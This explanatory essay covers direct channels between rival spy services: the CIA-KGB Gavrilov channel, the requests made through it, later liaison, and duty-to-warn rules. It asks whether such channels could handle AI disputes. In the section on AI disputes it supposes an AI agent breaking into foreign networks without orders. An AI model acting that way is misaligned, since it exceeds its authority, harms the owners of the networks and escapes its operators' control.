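# Direct channels between rival intelligence services, and their possible use in AI disputes

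## What a channel between rival spy services is

On 2 October 1990, the day before German reunification, two senior officers of the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) met two senior officers of the Soviet KGB in a KGB safe house in Karlshorst, a district of East Berlin. The Soviets had asked for the meeting to find out why so many of their colleagues were defecting to the West. They had set it up through a secret arrangement that the KGB named the Gavrilov channel. The Los Angeles Times' *An Extraordinary Link for Archenemies in Spying* was the first public account of the channel.

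A service-to-service channel is a recognised way for two rival intelligence services to contact each other directly, without going through diplomats. The best-documented example is the Gavrilov channel between the CIA and the KGB. The two services used a secure telephone line between their headquarters to arrange meetings at short notice, then talked in person.

"Recognised" in that definition means that the leaders of both services know about the contact and approve of it, so an officer who passes a message at one end can expect it to reach headquarters at the other. Officers of rival services also meet often because each side wants to recruit the other's people, but those meetings alone are not a channel. Leonid Shebarshin, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, told the Los Angeles Times that the contacts went through "a confidential but official channel". The officer speaks for his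 service because the contact is official, and the other side can hold the service to what he says. Hardly anyone else knows about a confidential contact, and those unaware of it can include people on the officer's own side whose job is to be suspicious of such meetings. A former CIA officer recalls in Just Security that he was holding approved talks with Libya's intelligence chief in the early 2000s when another American agency found evidence of the meetings. That agency had a counterintelligence referral ready before the CIA's leadership dismissed the matter.

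A service-to-service channel is one kind of back-channel, which is any confidential line of communication that bypasses official diplomatic channels. Political leaders like back-channels, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kushner flap*, because they can speak frankly, keep half-formed ideas away from public criticism, and give opponents at home no time to organise. Spy services have the more mundane reason that if one of their officers vanishes, the other country's foreign ministry probably does not know where he is, and the rival service would prefer that it not find out.

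### What it gets confused with

Liaison is contact and exchange of information between the intelligence services of different states, usually friendly ones. The Congressional Research Service counts hundreds of American liaison agreements in *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* (2019). Most are classified, and none is legally binding. The closest allies exchange information daily and partly automatically, to the point where British and American readers of a signals intelligence report often cannot tell which country produced it.

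The boundary between such a channel and liaison is blurry. The Congressional Research Service lists Russia, China, Syria and Libya among the adversaries with which American services have had liaison relationships, over a narrow range of shared interests, and it calls such exchanges the exception. A tip about a terrorist plot sent over a channel between the CIA and a Russian service is also liaison by any reasonable definition. But allies share intelligence unless they have a reason not to, while rivals need a new reason to share each message. American disclosure policy allows officials, in exceptional cases, to release intelligence to a recipient who will probably fail to protect it, provided that they expect the benefit to outweigh the damage.

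Intelligence officers can also carry messages for political leaders, and mistaking this for a service-to-service channel is the confusion that causes the most trouble. In a service-to-service channel, the services discuss their own business, meaning their people, their operations and what they have found out. The United States and North Korea have no diplomatic relations, but senior intelligence officials have carried personal messages between the president and the North Korean leader, over a link between the two countries' services that dates from 2009. In such a case the officers only deliver what the leaders have to say, which may have nothing to do with espionage.

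Leaders have reasons to send messages through intelligence officers. The former CIA officer in Just Security argues that autocrats, whose security services outrank their diplomats, assume the same is true in Washington and so treat the CIA as the better-informed and more discreet partner. But governments can easily misjudge whom an intelligence officer speaks for. In the early 1960s, American officials took two Soviet intelligence officers in Washington, Georgi Bolshakov and Alexander Feklisov, for messengers from the Soviet leader. *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing* (Usdin, 2018) describes the results as confusing as well as clarifying.

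The best-known hotline, between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963 and was meant to keep the two governments from stumbling into nuclear war. According to the online Crypto Museum, it began as a pair of teleprinter links, not a red telephone, and later used fax machines and then computers. Military hotlines serve a similar purpose between defence ministries, or between commanders whose ships and aircraft operate close together. Governments usually announce their hotlines, because part of their value comes from everyone knowing they exist. The Gavrilov telephone is sometimes called a hotline too, and the equipment fits that description, but intelligence officers used it, usually to arrange meetings.

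Finally, a secret negotiation aims at a particular bargain and ends when the parties reach it or give up. Diplomats, political advisers and spies can all conduct one. Henry Kissinger did so when he flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing to prepare President Nixon's opening to China. *A Case for Clandestine Diplomacy* uses "clandestine diplomacy" for secret negotiations in which intelligence officers are the main people seeking a diplomatic settlement with an adversary. A Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima describes a recent example, in which a veteran Russian intelligence officer met CIA officials every few weeks, in hotels booked under false names, until they had agreed a prisoner exchange that freed 24 people. A channel doesn't end with a particular bargain, and it can go unused for years and still be available when needed.

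The same two people can move between these activities. The Libyan talks started as a negotiation over compensation for the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 and turned into regular meetings about al-Qaeda. At one of those meetings, the Libyan intelligence chief offered up his country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. So the labels describe what a contact is doing at a given moment. They are still worth keeping apart, because a message about a missing officer and a message from a president need different people to vouch for them.

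### The services, and who can answer a complaint

Six services matter most here. The main distinction is whether a service collects secrets abroad, does counterintelligence (finding and stopping other countries' spies), or both.

The CIA collects intelligence abroad, largely by recruiting foreigners who have access to secrets. It also coordinates all American intelligence agencies' dealings with foreign services, and its station chief in each country manages those contacts day to day. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the lead agency for counterintelligence inside the United States and, unlike the CIA, can arrest people.

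The KGB handled both foreign intelligence and counterintelligence for the Soviet Union until it was dissolved in December 1991. Its First Chief Directorate spied abroad and its Second Chief Directorate watched foreigners inside the country, while other parts of the organisation suppressed dissent. In Russia, the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) took over most of the spying abroad, and the Federal Security Service (FSB) took over counterintelligence and most domestic security. The military intelligence agency, the GRU, has always been separate.

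Like the KGB, China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) both collects intelligence abroad and catches spies at home. It is the country's main civilian intelligence service, and it also runs hacking operations.

This division of labour determines which service can answer a complaint. Suppose a Russian intelligence officer disappears in a third country. The SVR wants to know whether he defected, and the CIA is the American service most likely to know. If he disappears in New York, the FBI may be holding him, and the CIA would have to ask. If somebody drugs an American diplomat in Moscow, which is the FSB's territory, the SVR can truthfully reply that it knows nothing, but its denial is of little use because the complaint went to the wrong service.

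The choice of attendees at Karlshorst reflects this. The CIA sent Milton Bearden, whose division ran operations against the Soviet Union, and Hugh Price, the agency's chief of counterintelligence. They met Rem Krassilnikov and Leonid Nikitenko, whom the Los Angeles Times calls the chieftains of KGB counterintelligence. The meeting brought together officials from a service that was losing officers and the service that was receiving them.

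The CIA now has two Russian counterparts, the FSB and the SVR, and talks to both. Its director, John Ratcliffe, told a security forum in California in December 2026 that American services had always had a channel to their colleagues in the FSB and that he keeps up contact with the Russian services himself, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Глава ЦРУ сообщил о контактах с российскими спецслужбами* (2026). He was answering questions about his trip to Moscow that August, when he met the head of the SVR, Sergei Naryshkin. The two had agreed on regular contact in a telephone call in March 2025, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported from the Russian state news agency TASS. A few months later Naryshkin said that either man could call the other at any time, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US, Russian spy chiefs agree to keep direct line open, Moscow says*. Because these accounts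 come from spy chiefs and Russian state media, they are decent evidence that the channels exist but poor evidence of what the services discuss through them.

### Why rivals have anything to discuss

The officers at the Gavrilov meetings could discuss a fairly short list of subjects on which silence might harm both sides. Neither side uses such a channel to ask the other to stop spying. The Los Angeles Times reports that the officers politely ignored the espionage war outside the room.

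Missing officers are among the main subjects these channels deal with. When an intelligence officer vanishes abroad, his service has to decide whether he has defected, had an accident, been killed by a criminal, or been kidnapped by the rival. Kidnapping invites retaliation, and from headquarters it can look very much like defection. A retired senior CIA official told The Moscow Times, in *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels*, that the Soviets had "persuaded themselves we were drugging and kidnapping their officers". Often only the rival service can correct such a belief, but the service that asks knows its rival has an obvious motive to deny everything.

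Threats from third parties are easier to talk about. One country's spies may be listening to a terrorist group that is planning to attack the other country. Passing on a warning can expose the source, but even services that dislike each other can both want to prevent the attack.

The hardest subject is an operation that the other side might misread or will not tolerate. A former intelligence official told The Moscow Times that the CIA and the KGB met when one of them feared that the other had gone "out of bounds". No treaty sets those bounds. They plainly allow stealing documents and recruiting traitors but not killing the other service's officers, and much in between is unsettled. Complaining over the channel is one of the few ways, other than retaliating, that a service can tell its rival what it considers out of bounds.

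Deconfliction is the usual term for telling a rival enough about an action or incident to prevent a misreading or a clash. Saying enough is difficult because the details that would convince the rival are often the ones a service most wants to hide.

Together, these subjects give a channel the jobs of asking questions, giving warnings and managing incidents. A channel could be good at one of these jobs and useless at another, because they have different requirements. A service that asks a question needs an answer it can believe from someone with a motive to lie. A warning requires less trust, because the recipient can often check it or take precautions that do little harm if it turns out to be false. Managing an incident requires speed and someone at the other end with the authority to stop whatever is happening.

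### The AI disputes

Disputes over artificial intelligence may need all three jobs, and explaining why requires a few terms. A trained AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets these numbers and takes a great deal of computing. Running the model means doing arithmetic with them. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model. The owner may not notice the copying, because the original files are still there. Model theft means taking a model's weights without permission.

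Distillation is another way to obtain a model's abilities. A developer sends many questions to someone else's model, saves the answers, and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The new model can acquire much of the original's ability without anyone accessing the original's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the technique itself is unobjectionable, and the dispute is about permission. People disagree about whether unauthorised distillation counts as theft, so it needs its own name.

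An AI agent is a program in which a model receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands on a computer, and takes many steps without a person approving each one. An AI intrusion is a computer break-in that an agent largely carries out, whether on a state's orders or without orders.

Attribution, which means working out and showing who carried out an intrusion, normally ends with a person or organisation that intended it. But an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network without orders leaves the same kind of traces as one that a spy service sent. A complaint about such a break-in is awkward to answer, because the government of the country the agent came from may first hear of it from the victim. The agent may also belong to a private company with no connection to any intelligence service. This worsens the old problem of complaints going to the wrong recipient.

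In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That agreement is between governments, and contact lines for hacking disputes already existed. The question is whether a channel between the spy services, like the one the CIA and the KGB kept, could settle or at least contain disputes over AI intrusions and model theft, and whether it could do anything the other channels cannot.

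## How the CIA and the KGB met and what they asked each other, 1976–1999

Two American reporters uncovered most of what outsiders know about these meetings. James Risen disclosed the Gavrilov channel in a 1997 Los Angeles Times article, for which several former officers of both services spoke to him on the record. Walter Pincus of the Washington Post followed in 1999 with an article that The Moscow Times reprinted, relying mostly on former American officials whom he did not name. The two reporters give much the same account of events from 1989 onwards, but they disagree about how the contacts began and whether they lapsed in the 1980s.

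Risen later wrote a history of the period, *The Main Enemy*, with Milton Bearden, the CIA officer at the American end of the channel in its last years. Other writers rely heavily on the book, so it matters how it was put together. In the preface to the Russian edition, Bearden and Risen explain that the dialogue comes from the memories of one or more people who were present. Except for an extract from one cable, the CIA cables in the book are their own reconstructions, written in the style of real ones. Bearden narrates in the first person throughout, even in chapters that Risen wrote. The CIA read Bearden's part before publication and asked for changes, which the two men call minor.

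Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB colonel who had spied for Britain, reviewed Bearden's book warmly in *Who Has Really Won?*, writing that Bearden's only mistake was the title. His opinion has some value on how the KGB worked, but he had escaped to the West in 1985 and could not have witnessed the later meetings.

An article in the CIA's own journal mentions the secure telephone but doesn't independently confirm it. In the introduction to Tellaray (2012), in *At Cold War's End*, Michael Sulick writes that the chief of the CIA's Soviet Division had a special telephone to the KGB on their desk. He cites Bearden and Risen's book for the detail. As a former head of the CIA's clandestine service, Sulick was in a position to know if it was wrong, which makes it somewhat more credible.

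The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990) is the American record of a meeting on 9 February 1990 between Robert Gates, then deputity national security adviser and formerly the CIA's second-in-command, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the chairman of the KGB. They talked for more than two hours at KGB headquarters in Moscow. This was not one of the working meetings that Bearden and his counterparts held, but Gates referred to "existing channels" through which either side could arrange a special meeting. The record therefore confirms, without relying on anyone's memory, that the two services had a standing way to reach each other by early 1990.

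### Arranging a meeting

Pincus reports that two CIA directors ordered officers to meet the KGB, William Colby about a murder and William Casey about a kidnapping. The accounts also describe Soviet counterintelligence officers approaching the CIA, but give less detail about who had told them to.

The request then had to reach the other service. Twice in the 1980s the KGB did this by approaching the CIA's station chief in Moscow, the officer in charge of American spying in the city. The KGB's counterintelligence officers followed the CIA's people around Moscow every day and knew who the station chief was, but he had every reason to suspect a trap.

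The American end of the secure telephone line was in Bearden's office at CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia, so the KGB could reach the head of the Soviet Division without involving an embassy.

Early meetings took place in neutral cities, especially Vienna, but later ones were on the KGB's own premises or in the Soviet capital. The Americans went to the Soviet embassy in Helsinki in 1989 and to the KGB's safe house (a building it secretly controlled) in East Berlin in 1990, and Bearden took a delegation to Moscow in July 1991. Perhaps the Americans had grown less nervous, or perhaps the Soviets, who by then wanted the meetings more, found it easier to host.

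Neither service let an officer attend a meeting alone. According to the Los Angeles Times, both feared that moles (spies inside a service who work for its rival) might use the channel as an officially approved way to meet the people they reported to. With a colleague in the room, a mole could not hand over secrets unnoticed. The Intercept's *The CIA Had a Rule Against Meeting the KGB Alone* (2018), which Risen also wrote, adds that the rule protected innocent officers too, because a CIA officer who had met the KGB alone could never prove afterwards what he had said, and might spend the rest of his career under suspicion.

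The CIA sent senior officials, which suggests that it took the meetings seriously. According to the Los Angeles Times, Burton Gerber, the chief of the Soviet Division, and David Blee, the chief of counterintelligence, went to the first sessions. Two other chiefs of counterintelligence also took part. Gus Hathaway went to Helsinki, and Hugh Price went with Bearden to East Berlin. The chief of counterintelligence was responsible for catching traitors within the CIA, and he was the natural person to send because much of what the KGB wanted to discuss was counterintelligence.

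When the meetings began, President Reagan was publicly calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, and only a handful of senior officials at CIA headquarters knew that their colleagues were talking to the KGB. The secrecy eventually caused friction. Bearden later said that many of his critics inside the agency "didn't know about Gavrilov and didn't see what I saw".

There were also limits on what to discuss, at least in principle. Gates told Kryuchkov in February 1990 that the Americans preferred not to use the intelligence channel for political issues, and that the two of them should not meet without their foreign ministers' knowledge. Kryuchkov nodded. But by then they had already discussed the Soviet economy, the independence movements in the Baltic republics and whether a united Germany could belong to NATO, and at the end Kryuchkov promised to pass Gates's messages to the Soviet leader,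 Mikhail Gorbachev. The White House memorandum gives these political subjects far more space than intelligence business, perhaps because Gates worked for the president at this point and not for the CIA. Two division chiefs meeting about a missing officer probably found it easier to avoid politics.

### When it began

The three published accounts of how the channel began differ by as much as seven or eight years on the date. Pincus starts with a meeting in Vienna in 1976. Risen wrote in 1997 that the CIA "took the first tentative steps" in the early 1980s. In 2018, in The Intercept, he wrote that the KGB made the first move in 1983, when it proposed a secret channel to Carl Gebhardt, the CIA's station chief in Moscow. Risen also placed the Russian poet the channel was named after in the eighteenth century in his first article and in the nineteenth in his second.

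Checking who held which job reconciles most of these accounts. The translator's notes in the Russian edition of *The Main Enemy* list Gerber as the CIA's Moscow station chief from 1980 to 1982 and Murat Natirboff as chief from 1984, so Gebhardt could have been chief in 1983, as The Intercept reports. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), a study of a KGB deception operation, reports that Gerber took over the Soviet Division in the summer of 1984. If he was already division chief when he went to his first meeting, as the Los Angeles Times reports, that meeting took place no earlier than that summer.

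In March 1984 militants in Beirut kidnapped William Buckley, the CIA's station chief there, and by that summer the CIA urgently wanted to ask the KGB about him. Pincus reports that Casey ordered a meeting with the KGB about Buckley and that it took place in Vienna. The Los Angeles Times reports that Gerber and Blee held their early sessions in neutral cities such as Vienna, and that one of the first major requests concerned Buckley. Both accounts may well describe the same meeting. If so, the KGB proposed a standing channel in 1983 and the CIA first made serious use of it in 1984.

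Gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, on 23 December 1975, and Colby left the agency at the end of January 1976. If Colby ordered the Vienna meeting in 1976, as Pincus reports, he did so within about five weeks of the murder, which is quick but entirely possible. The story depends on unnamed American sources, and nothing in it suggests that the two services agreed on a lasting arrangement in Vienna. The 1976 meeting is therefore better understood as a single contact that showed such meetings were possible, and the channel proper as a product of the 1980s.

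The telephone line is easier to date. Risen wrote that the services had set it up "earlier in the Cold War", while Pincus connects it to the more formal channel that Bearden managed from 1989. Pincus's date is more likely. Every description of the telephone puts it in the office of the chief of the Soviet Division at the very end of the Cold War, and Bearden is the only chief described as using it. Also, when the KGB wanted to revive the contacts in 1988, it sent a general to talk to the CIA's man in Moscow, which would have been odd if it had a working line to Langley. The disagreement may just be loose wording, since somebody writing in 1997 could fairly describe 1989 as earlier in the Cold War than October 1990.

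### The lapse and the restart

The KGB gave the CIA little help over Buckley, and according to the Los Angeles Times the channel then languished for several years. Bearden recalled that "nothing much came of it for a long time". Pincus, however, writes that the two sides used it after 1984 whenever one of them had a problem. He doesn't date his examples, so some could be from the busier period after 1989. Bearden is a named witness who ran the Soviet Division, and the fact that the KGB had to reopen the subject in 1988 supports his account.

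The two services still had contact at a higher level during the lapse. In December 1987, when Gorbachev came to Washington to see Reagan, Gates had dinner with Kryuchkov, who then ran the KGB's foreign intelligence arm and became chairman of the KGB the following year. Gates was the CIA's deputy director at the time, according to an article from DVIDS, the American military's news service. Pincus mistakenly calls him the acting director.

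Gates told an audience in Moscow years later that the meeting was meant to prevent mistakes and misunderstandings and let both sides clear the air. He remembered complaining to Kryuchkov about the listening devices the Americans had removed from their new embassy in Moscow. Kryuchkov asked whether he would like to see the warehouse full of devices the Soviets had taken out of their new embassy in Washington. There may be a written record of the dinner. The Ronald Reagan Library's list of papers withheld from a folder on the 1987 summit includes a memorandum of conversation and a note to Gates about one, along with the words "dinner meeting". The list does not name Kryuchkov, so linking these papers to the dinner is a guess.

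The two men met again in May 1989, and Kryuchkov mentioned that meeting when he received Gates the following February. These meetings were no substitute for the working channel, because a dinner between senior officials every year or two was not a practical way to find out what had happened to a major who had just gone missing.

Rem Krassilnikov tried to revive the working channel in 1988. As head of the department of KGB counterintelligence that dealt with Americans in Moscow, he had spent the middle of the decade arresting the CIA's agents there, using information from traitors inside the American services. By 1987 the CIA had lost virtually all of its agents in Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Krassilnikov, Bane of The CIA, Dead at 76*. His officers often arrested an agent in secret and then lay in wait for the CIA officer who came to meet him.

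Krassilnikov put the idea to Jack Downing, who had become the CIA's station chief in Moscow. Downing did not respond. "I think he thought it was a trick," Krassilnikov told Risen.

Downing was already the target of a different trick. In May 1987, on the overnight train from Moscow to Leningrad, a KGB counterintelligence officer named Aleksandr Zhomov had passed him some documents and an offer to spy for the United States. According to Orleans, the KGB had sent Zhomov to persuade the CIA that it had lost its agents to good Soviet surveillance and sloppy American methods, not to a traitor at Langley. Zhomov told Downing to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas every Friday night and leave his car unlocked, so that Zhomov could go through the briefcase inside and swap papers. Gerber and his deputy had suspected Zhomov from the start, but they thought that even a false volunteer might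 reveal what the KGB wanted them to believe. By the time Krassilnikov proposed frank talks, Downing had spent months wondering whether Zhomov, one of Krassilnikov's officers, was lying to him.

The meetings resumed in 1989, as communist governments across Eastern Europe were losing power. The first was at the Soviet embassy in Helsinki. Hathaway left his wallet behind, and a car full of KGB officers raced through the city centre to return it.

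After that the services met more often. The CIA had doubts about Zhomov, and in the summer of 1990 it offered to smuggle him out of the Soviet Union with an altered American passport. He was to travel through Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki. He never arrived, and the CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along. Bearden, who had recommended the attempt, met Krassilnikov in East Berlin less than three months later.

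In the months after the Wall opened, so many Soviet citizens in East Berlin offered secrets in exchange for a way out that the CIA was screening four of them a week, Sulick recalls in his introduction to Tellaray. The agency resettled more than a dozen Soviet defectors in the United States between 1989 and 1991, and younger KGB majors and colonels were the largest group. At Karlshorst, in East Berlin, Leonid Nikitenko asked Bearden why so many of the KGB's best people were leaving. Bearden replied, "The dogs don't like the dog food," which Nikitenko did not understand.

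### What each side asked for

The table lists the main requests. "Not reported" means the account of the request gives no answer or result. This is common, so any general judgment of the channel should be cautious.

| Matter | Who asked, and for what | Answer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder of Richard Welch in Athens, 1975 | CIA: did the KGB have any part in it? | An angry reaction from the senior KGB officer | The CIA made clear that it would not tolerate such killings | The Moscow Times |
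| Kidnapping of William Buckley in Beirut, 1984 | CIA: help in finding out what had happened to him | Little help | Buckley died in captivity and the contacts lapsed | Los Angeles Times |
| Soviet officers supposedly drugged or kidnapped; one killed in Peru | KGB: suspected the CIA | Not reported | Not reported | The Moscow Times |
| Soviet diplomat who vanished in India | KGB: what had become of him? | Not reported | Not reported | Los Angeles Times |
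| Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, 1990 | CIA: cooperation against Iraq | The services discussed it | Not reported | The Moscow Times |
| KGB officers who disappeared, mainly 1989–1991 | KGB: where were they? | A set phrase meaning that they had defected | The KGB learned that they were alive and in American hands | Los Angeles Times |
| General Dmitri Polyakov, an American spy | Gates: what had happened to him? | The Soviets had shot him in 1988 | The Americans had the KGB chairman's word on his fate | The White House |
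| Family of Oleg Gordievsky | Gates: let them leave | Refusal | None | The Moscow Times |
| Sudden death of Leonid Nikitenko in Brazil, 1991 | KGB: was it murder? | A heart attack | The KGB accepted the finding | Los Angeles Times |

In the Welch case, the CIA both asked a question and made a threat. Colby wanted to know whether the KGB had played any role, but one of Pincus's sources mainly remembers the Americans saying at the meeting that they "won't stand for it". The senior Soviet officer was angry. The same source claims that the KGB "remembered the representation" (the formal complaint), though an American official could only have inferred this from how the KGB behaved afterwards.

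Pincus then attributes the murder to a Cypriot terrorist group, which appears to be a mistake. A Greek far-left organisation, 17 November, claimed the killing as its first attack, and its later murders with the same pistol made the claim credible. Greek police did not break up the group until 2002, three years after Pincus wrote. Almost nobody had heard of 17 November in January 1976, so Colby's question was sensible. But the KGB could offer little except a denial, which the CIA had no good way to check.

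The CIA wanted active help in Buckley's case. His kidnappers belonged to Islamic Jihad, an Iranian-backed militant group, and the Soviets had contacts in Lebanon that the Americans lacked. The request was awkward for the KGB, which had planned in the late 1970s to have local Islamic radicals kidnap a different CIA officer in Beirut. Yuri Andropov, then KGB chairman, cancelled that plan at the last minute because he feared the two services would end up attacking each other's officers in turn.

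Both reporters accept that the KGB had no part in kidnapping Buckley, but it may have known more than it told the CIA. Oleg Kalugin, the KGB general who thought up the earlier plot, told Risen he was convinced that somebody had sold Soviet intelligence the transcripts of Buckley's interrogation. Kalugin had lost his post in foreign intelligence in 1980, though, so he had no first-hand knowledge of this. If he was right, the KGB had a strong reason not to help, because any real answer would have revealed that it had the transcripts.

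The Soviets complained to the CIA about drugging and kidnapping. The retired CIA official who described these complaints to Pincus said that after an officer's death in Peru, the Soviets "thought we had been too aggressive". He did not say how the CIA replied, or whether the KGB ever changed its mind.

The two sides developed a routine for discussing defectors. When an officer vanished, the KGB would politely ask whether the Americans knew what had become of him. The CIA would reply that the man was "well, has freedom of movement, and is in another country". Both sides understood that he was living in the United States under the CIA's care. Knowing that he was neither dead nor a prisoner, the KGB could call off its search and stop thinking about revenge. The CIA did not have to reveal where he lived or what he was telling it, or even explicitly admit that it had him. The KGB could probably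 check some of these replies against reports from Aldrich Ames, its spy inside the CIA.

The Americans made the same kind of inquiry when Gates asked Kryuchkov to say frankly what had happened to Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who had spied for the United States for two decades. Kryuchkov answered that the Soviets had shot him in 1988 and that Polyakov had told them everything. The American note-taker recorded Kryuchkov's words in English as "We know everything and you know everything."

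At the same meeting Gates pointed out that a man named Vladimir Apinidze had returned to the Soviet Union without publicity, and Kryuchkov nodded. It is unclear from the record who Apinidze was. Gates seems to have wanted credit for American discretion, a small favour that would make it easier to ask for one in return.

Kryuchkov also volunteered a list of people who, he said, were running drugs into Europe and the United States, and asked Gates not to reveal where it had come from. The people on it were members of the Afghan opposition, whom the United States had armed against the Soviet army. Kryuchkov remarked with a smile that he was killing two birds with one stone. The names may have been accurate, but it was also plainly in the KGB's interest for Washington to act on them.

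The request about Gordievsky's family is hard to date. British intelligence smuggled Gordievsky out of Moscow in 1985, but his wife and daughters stayed behind and the Soviet authorities would not let them leave. Gates told Pincus that he tried and failed to get them released when he met Kryuchkov in Moscow in 1991, on a trip with Secretary of State James Baker. But the February 1990 meeting also took place during a Baker visit, and the White House memorandum lists only Apinidze and Polyakov as professional matters. Either Gates and Kryuchkov met again in 1991, or Gates or Pincus got the year wrong and the request belongs to another occasion, such as the one in May 1989. The family did not join Gordievsky in Britain until September 1991, when Kryuchkov was already in prison for his part in the coup against Gorbachev.

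Nikitenko's death is the strongest and best-attested example of the channel's usefulness. Within a year of puzzling over Bearden's joke, he died suddenly on a trip to Brazil. The KGB could not tell whether somebody had murdered him, and the CIA was an obvious suspect, so the KGB asked the CIA to look into it. The Americans asked their contacts in the Brazilian government and reported that he had died of a heart attack. Shebarshin, the Soviet foreign intelligence chief, told Risen that he believed the information and was grateful for it, which confirms the exchange from the KGB's side.

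In the requests that clearly worked, on Nikitenko, Polyakov and the defectors, the service that was asked already knew the answer or could get it with a few inquiries, and giving it did little harm. Nobody could help Polyakov by then, and the defectors were safely in the United States. By contrast, helping with Buckley might have exposed Soviet sources in Lebanon. Releasing Gordievsky's family would have rewarded a man the KGB regarded as a traitor, and shown other officers thinking of defecting that their families might be able to follow them.

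The sample is small, and its sources had reasons to remember some cases better than others. Bearden was defending his own record, and the retired KGB men who talked to Risen wanted recognition for their professionalism. Only the Polyakov exchange has a published written record from the time. The Nikitenko story has witnesses on both sides, but the accounts of the meeting about Welch and the complaints about drugging come only from unnamed Americans.

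### Open liaison, and the talks of 1999

The agenda had begun to widen before the Soviet Union collapsed. One of Pincus's sources said that during the preparations for the Gulf War in 1990, the two services discussed both Iraq and reducing their operations against each other. In July 1991, Bearden took a delegation to Moscow to discuss arms proliferation, chemical and biological weapons, and drugs. Services on reasonable terms ordinarily discuss such subjects, and the two sides could do so without a disappearance to prompt the talks.

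In August 1991 communist hard-liners, including Kryuchkov, tried to seize power from Gorbachev and failed. Kryuchkov's replacement at the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, was a reformer who saw contact with the Americans as a way to win back some respectability for the service after the coup attempt. Teams of CIA and KGB specialists began to hold conferences on drug trafficking and weapons of mass destruction, in place of the small secret meetings.

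The KGB had built listening devices into the structure of the new American embassy in Moscow during construction. Within a few months of the coup, Bakatin also gave the Americans, at their request, the plans showing where the devices were. No request in the Gavrilov meetings had ever produced anything comparable. It took a political collapse and a new chairman with no loyalty to the old service to get the plans released. Veteran KGB officers loathed Bakatin for it, believing he was giving away far too much.

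The KGB was gone by the end of the year, but some of its officers continued to deal with the Americans. Valentin Klimenko, the counterintelligence officer who had supervised the Zhomov deception, later worked as a liaison to the CIA for the FSB, according to Orleans. Zhomov, who had spent three years pretending to be an American agent, also later served as the FSB's liaison to the CIA in Moscow, exchanging information on common threats.

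Gates, who became CIA director in November 1991, made the new relationship public by visiting Moscow in 1992. He met Viktor Barannikov, head of the security ministry that then handled domestic counterintelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin received him in the Kremlin. The two sides disclosed only that they had discussed proposals for cooperation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian-U. S. Spies Open Up, a Lime*.

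The Belfer Center's *US and Russian Intelligence Cooperation during the Yeltsin Years* opens with a toast that a CIA director gave in Moscow. The speaker seems to have been Gates, on this visit. He called himself a cold warrior and admitted that he was uncomfortable with any suggestion that his presence might legitimise the KGB's role in a democratic Russia. He told his hosts that he had come because relations between the two countries required their services to work together where their interests met.

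The two sides kept spying on each other despite their liaison, and some officials wondered whether they could agree on rules for it. At a dinner in Washington in 1992, the Russian ambassador, Vladimir Lukin, asked Gates when they would get together and "make some new rules for spying on each other". The Los Angeles Times' *Spies Who Won't Come in From the Cold War* (1992) describes Gates as guardedly interested. He suggested that Lukin take the idea to Yevgeny Primakov, the head of the SVR.

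By 1999 American officials were using a back-channel to the Russian services for the narrower purpose of reducing the number of Russian intelligence officers working in the United States. This news prompted Pincus to write about the earlier meetings, but he mentions it in only one clause and does not say who took part in the talks, how large a cut the Americans wanted or what they offered in exchange.

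Unlike the requests about missing or murdered officers, this one could not be settled by supplying a fact. Russia would have had to permanently give up part of its ability to spy in a country where it had strong reasons to keep spying. The Americans would also have had trouble telling whether it had done so, since an intelligence officer under diplomatic cover looks on paper like any other diplomat. Whatever the talks produced did not satisfy Washington for long. In March 2001, a month after the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for spying for Moscow, the United States ordered about fifty Russian diplomats to leave, and Russia expelled a similar number of Americans.

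## Warning a rival of a terrorist attack

Most of the known messages in the Gavrilov channel were questions, but intelligence services also send rivals unrequested warnings of terrorist attacks. A rule called the duty to warn often requires American agencies to do this whether or not they like the recipient, and they have warned both Russia and Iran under it. Russia's FSB has sent the United States at least one important warning.

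### How intelligence becomes a warning

ODNI's *Duty to Warn* sets out the rule. James Clapper signed the directive in July 2015 as Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The obligation is in principle several decades older, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015).

If a US intelligence agency obtains "credible and specific" information that somebody is about to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group, it must warn the intended victims or the people responsible for protecting them. The rule covers foreigners as well as Americans, and it covers threats to buildings and other places. If the target is a concert hall in Moscow, the agency can warn the FSB, which is among those responsible for protecting it.

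An employee who comes across such information must report it to their own agency immediately. A senior officer then checks whether it is credible and specific enough for a meaningful warning, and a different senior officer decides whether to waive the duty to warn. Splitting the two decisions presumably makes it harder for an agency to call a report vague when it is really worried about exposing the source.

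The directive lists six examples of grounds for a waiver. An agency can stay silent if the victims already know about the threat, can't reasonably be reached, are in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, or are probably terrorists, drug traffickers or violent criminals themselves. The other two grounds, which matter most between rivals, apply when a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. Almost any warning to the FSB puts a source at some risk, so a lot depends on what the officer in charge considers undue. If the only doubt is whether the information meets the threshold, the agency should give the warning.

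Next, someone writes a version without anything that could identify the source. This version is called a tear line because it used to appear below a line where the reader could tear it off the page. The agency can deliver it in person or by other verifiable means, and anonymously if nothing else would protect the source. When an attack is very close, the agency can give the warning without consulting other agencies first, and then tell them within five days.

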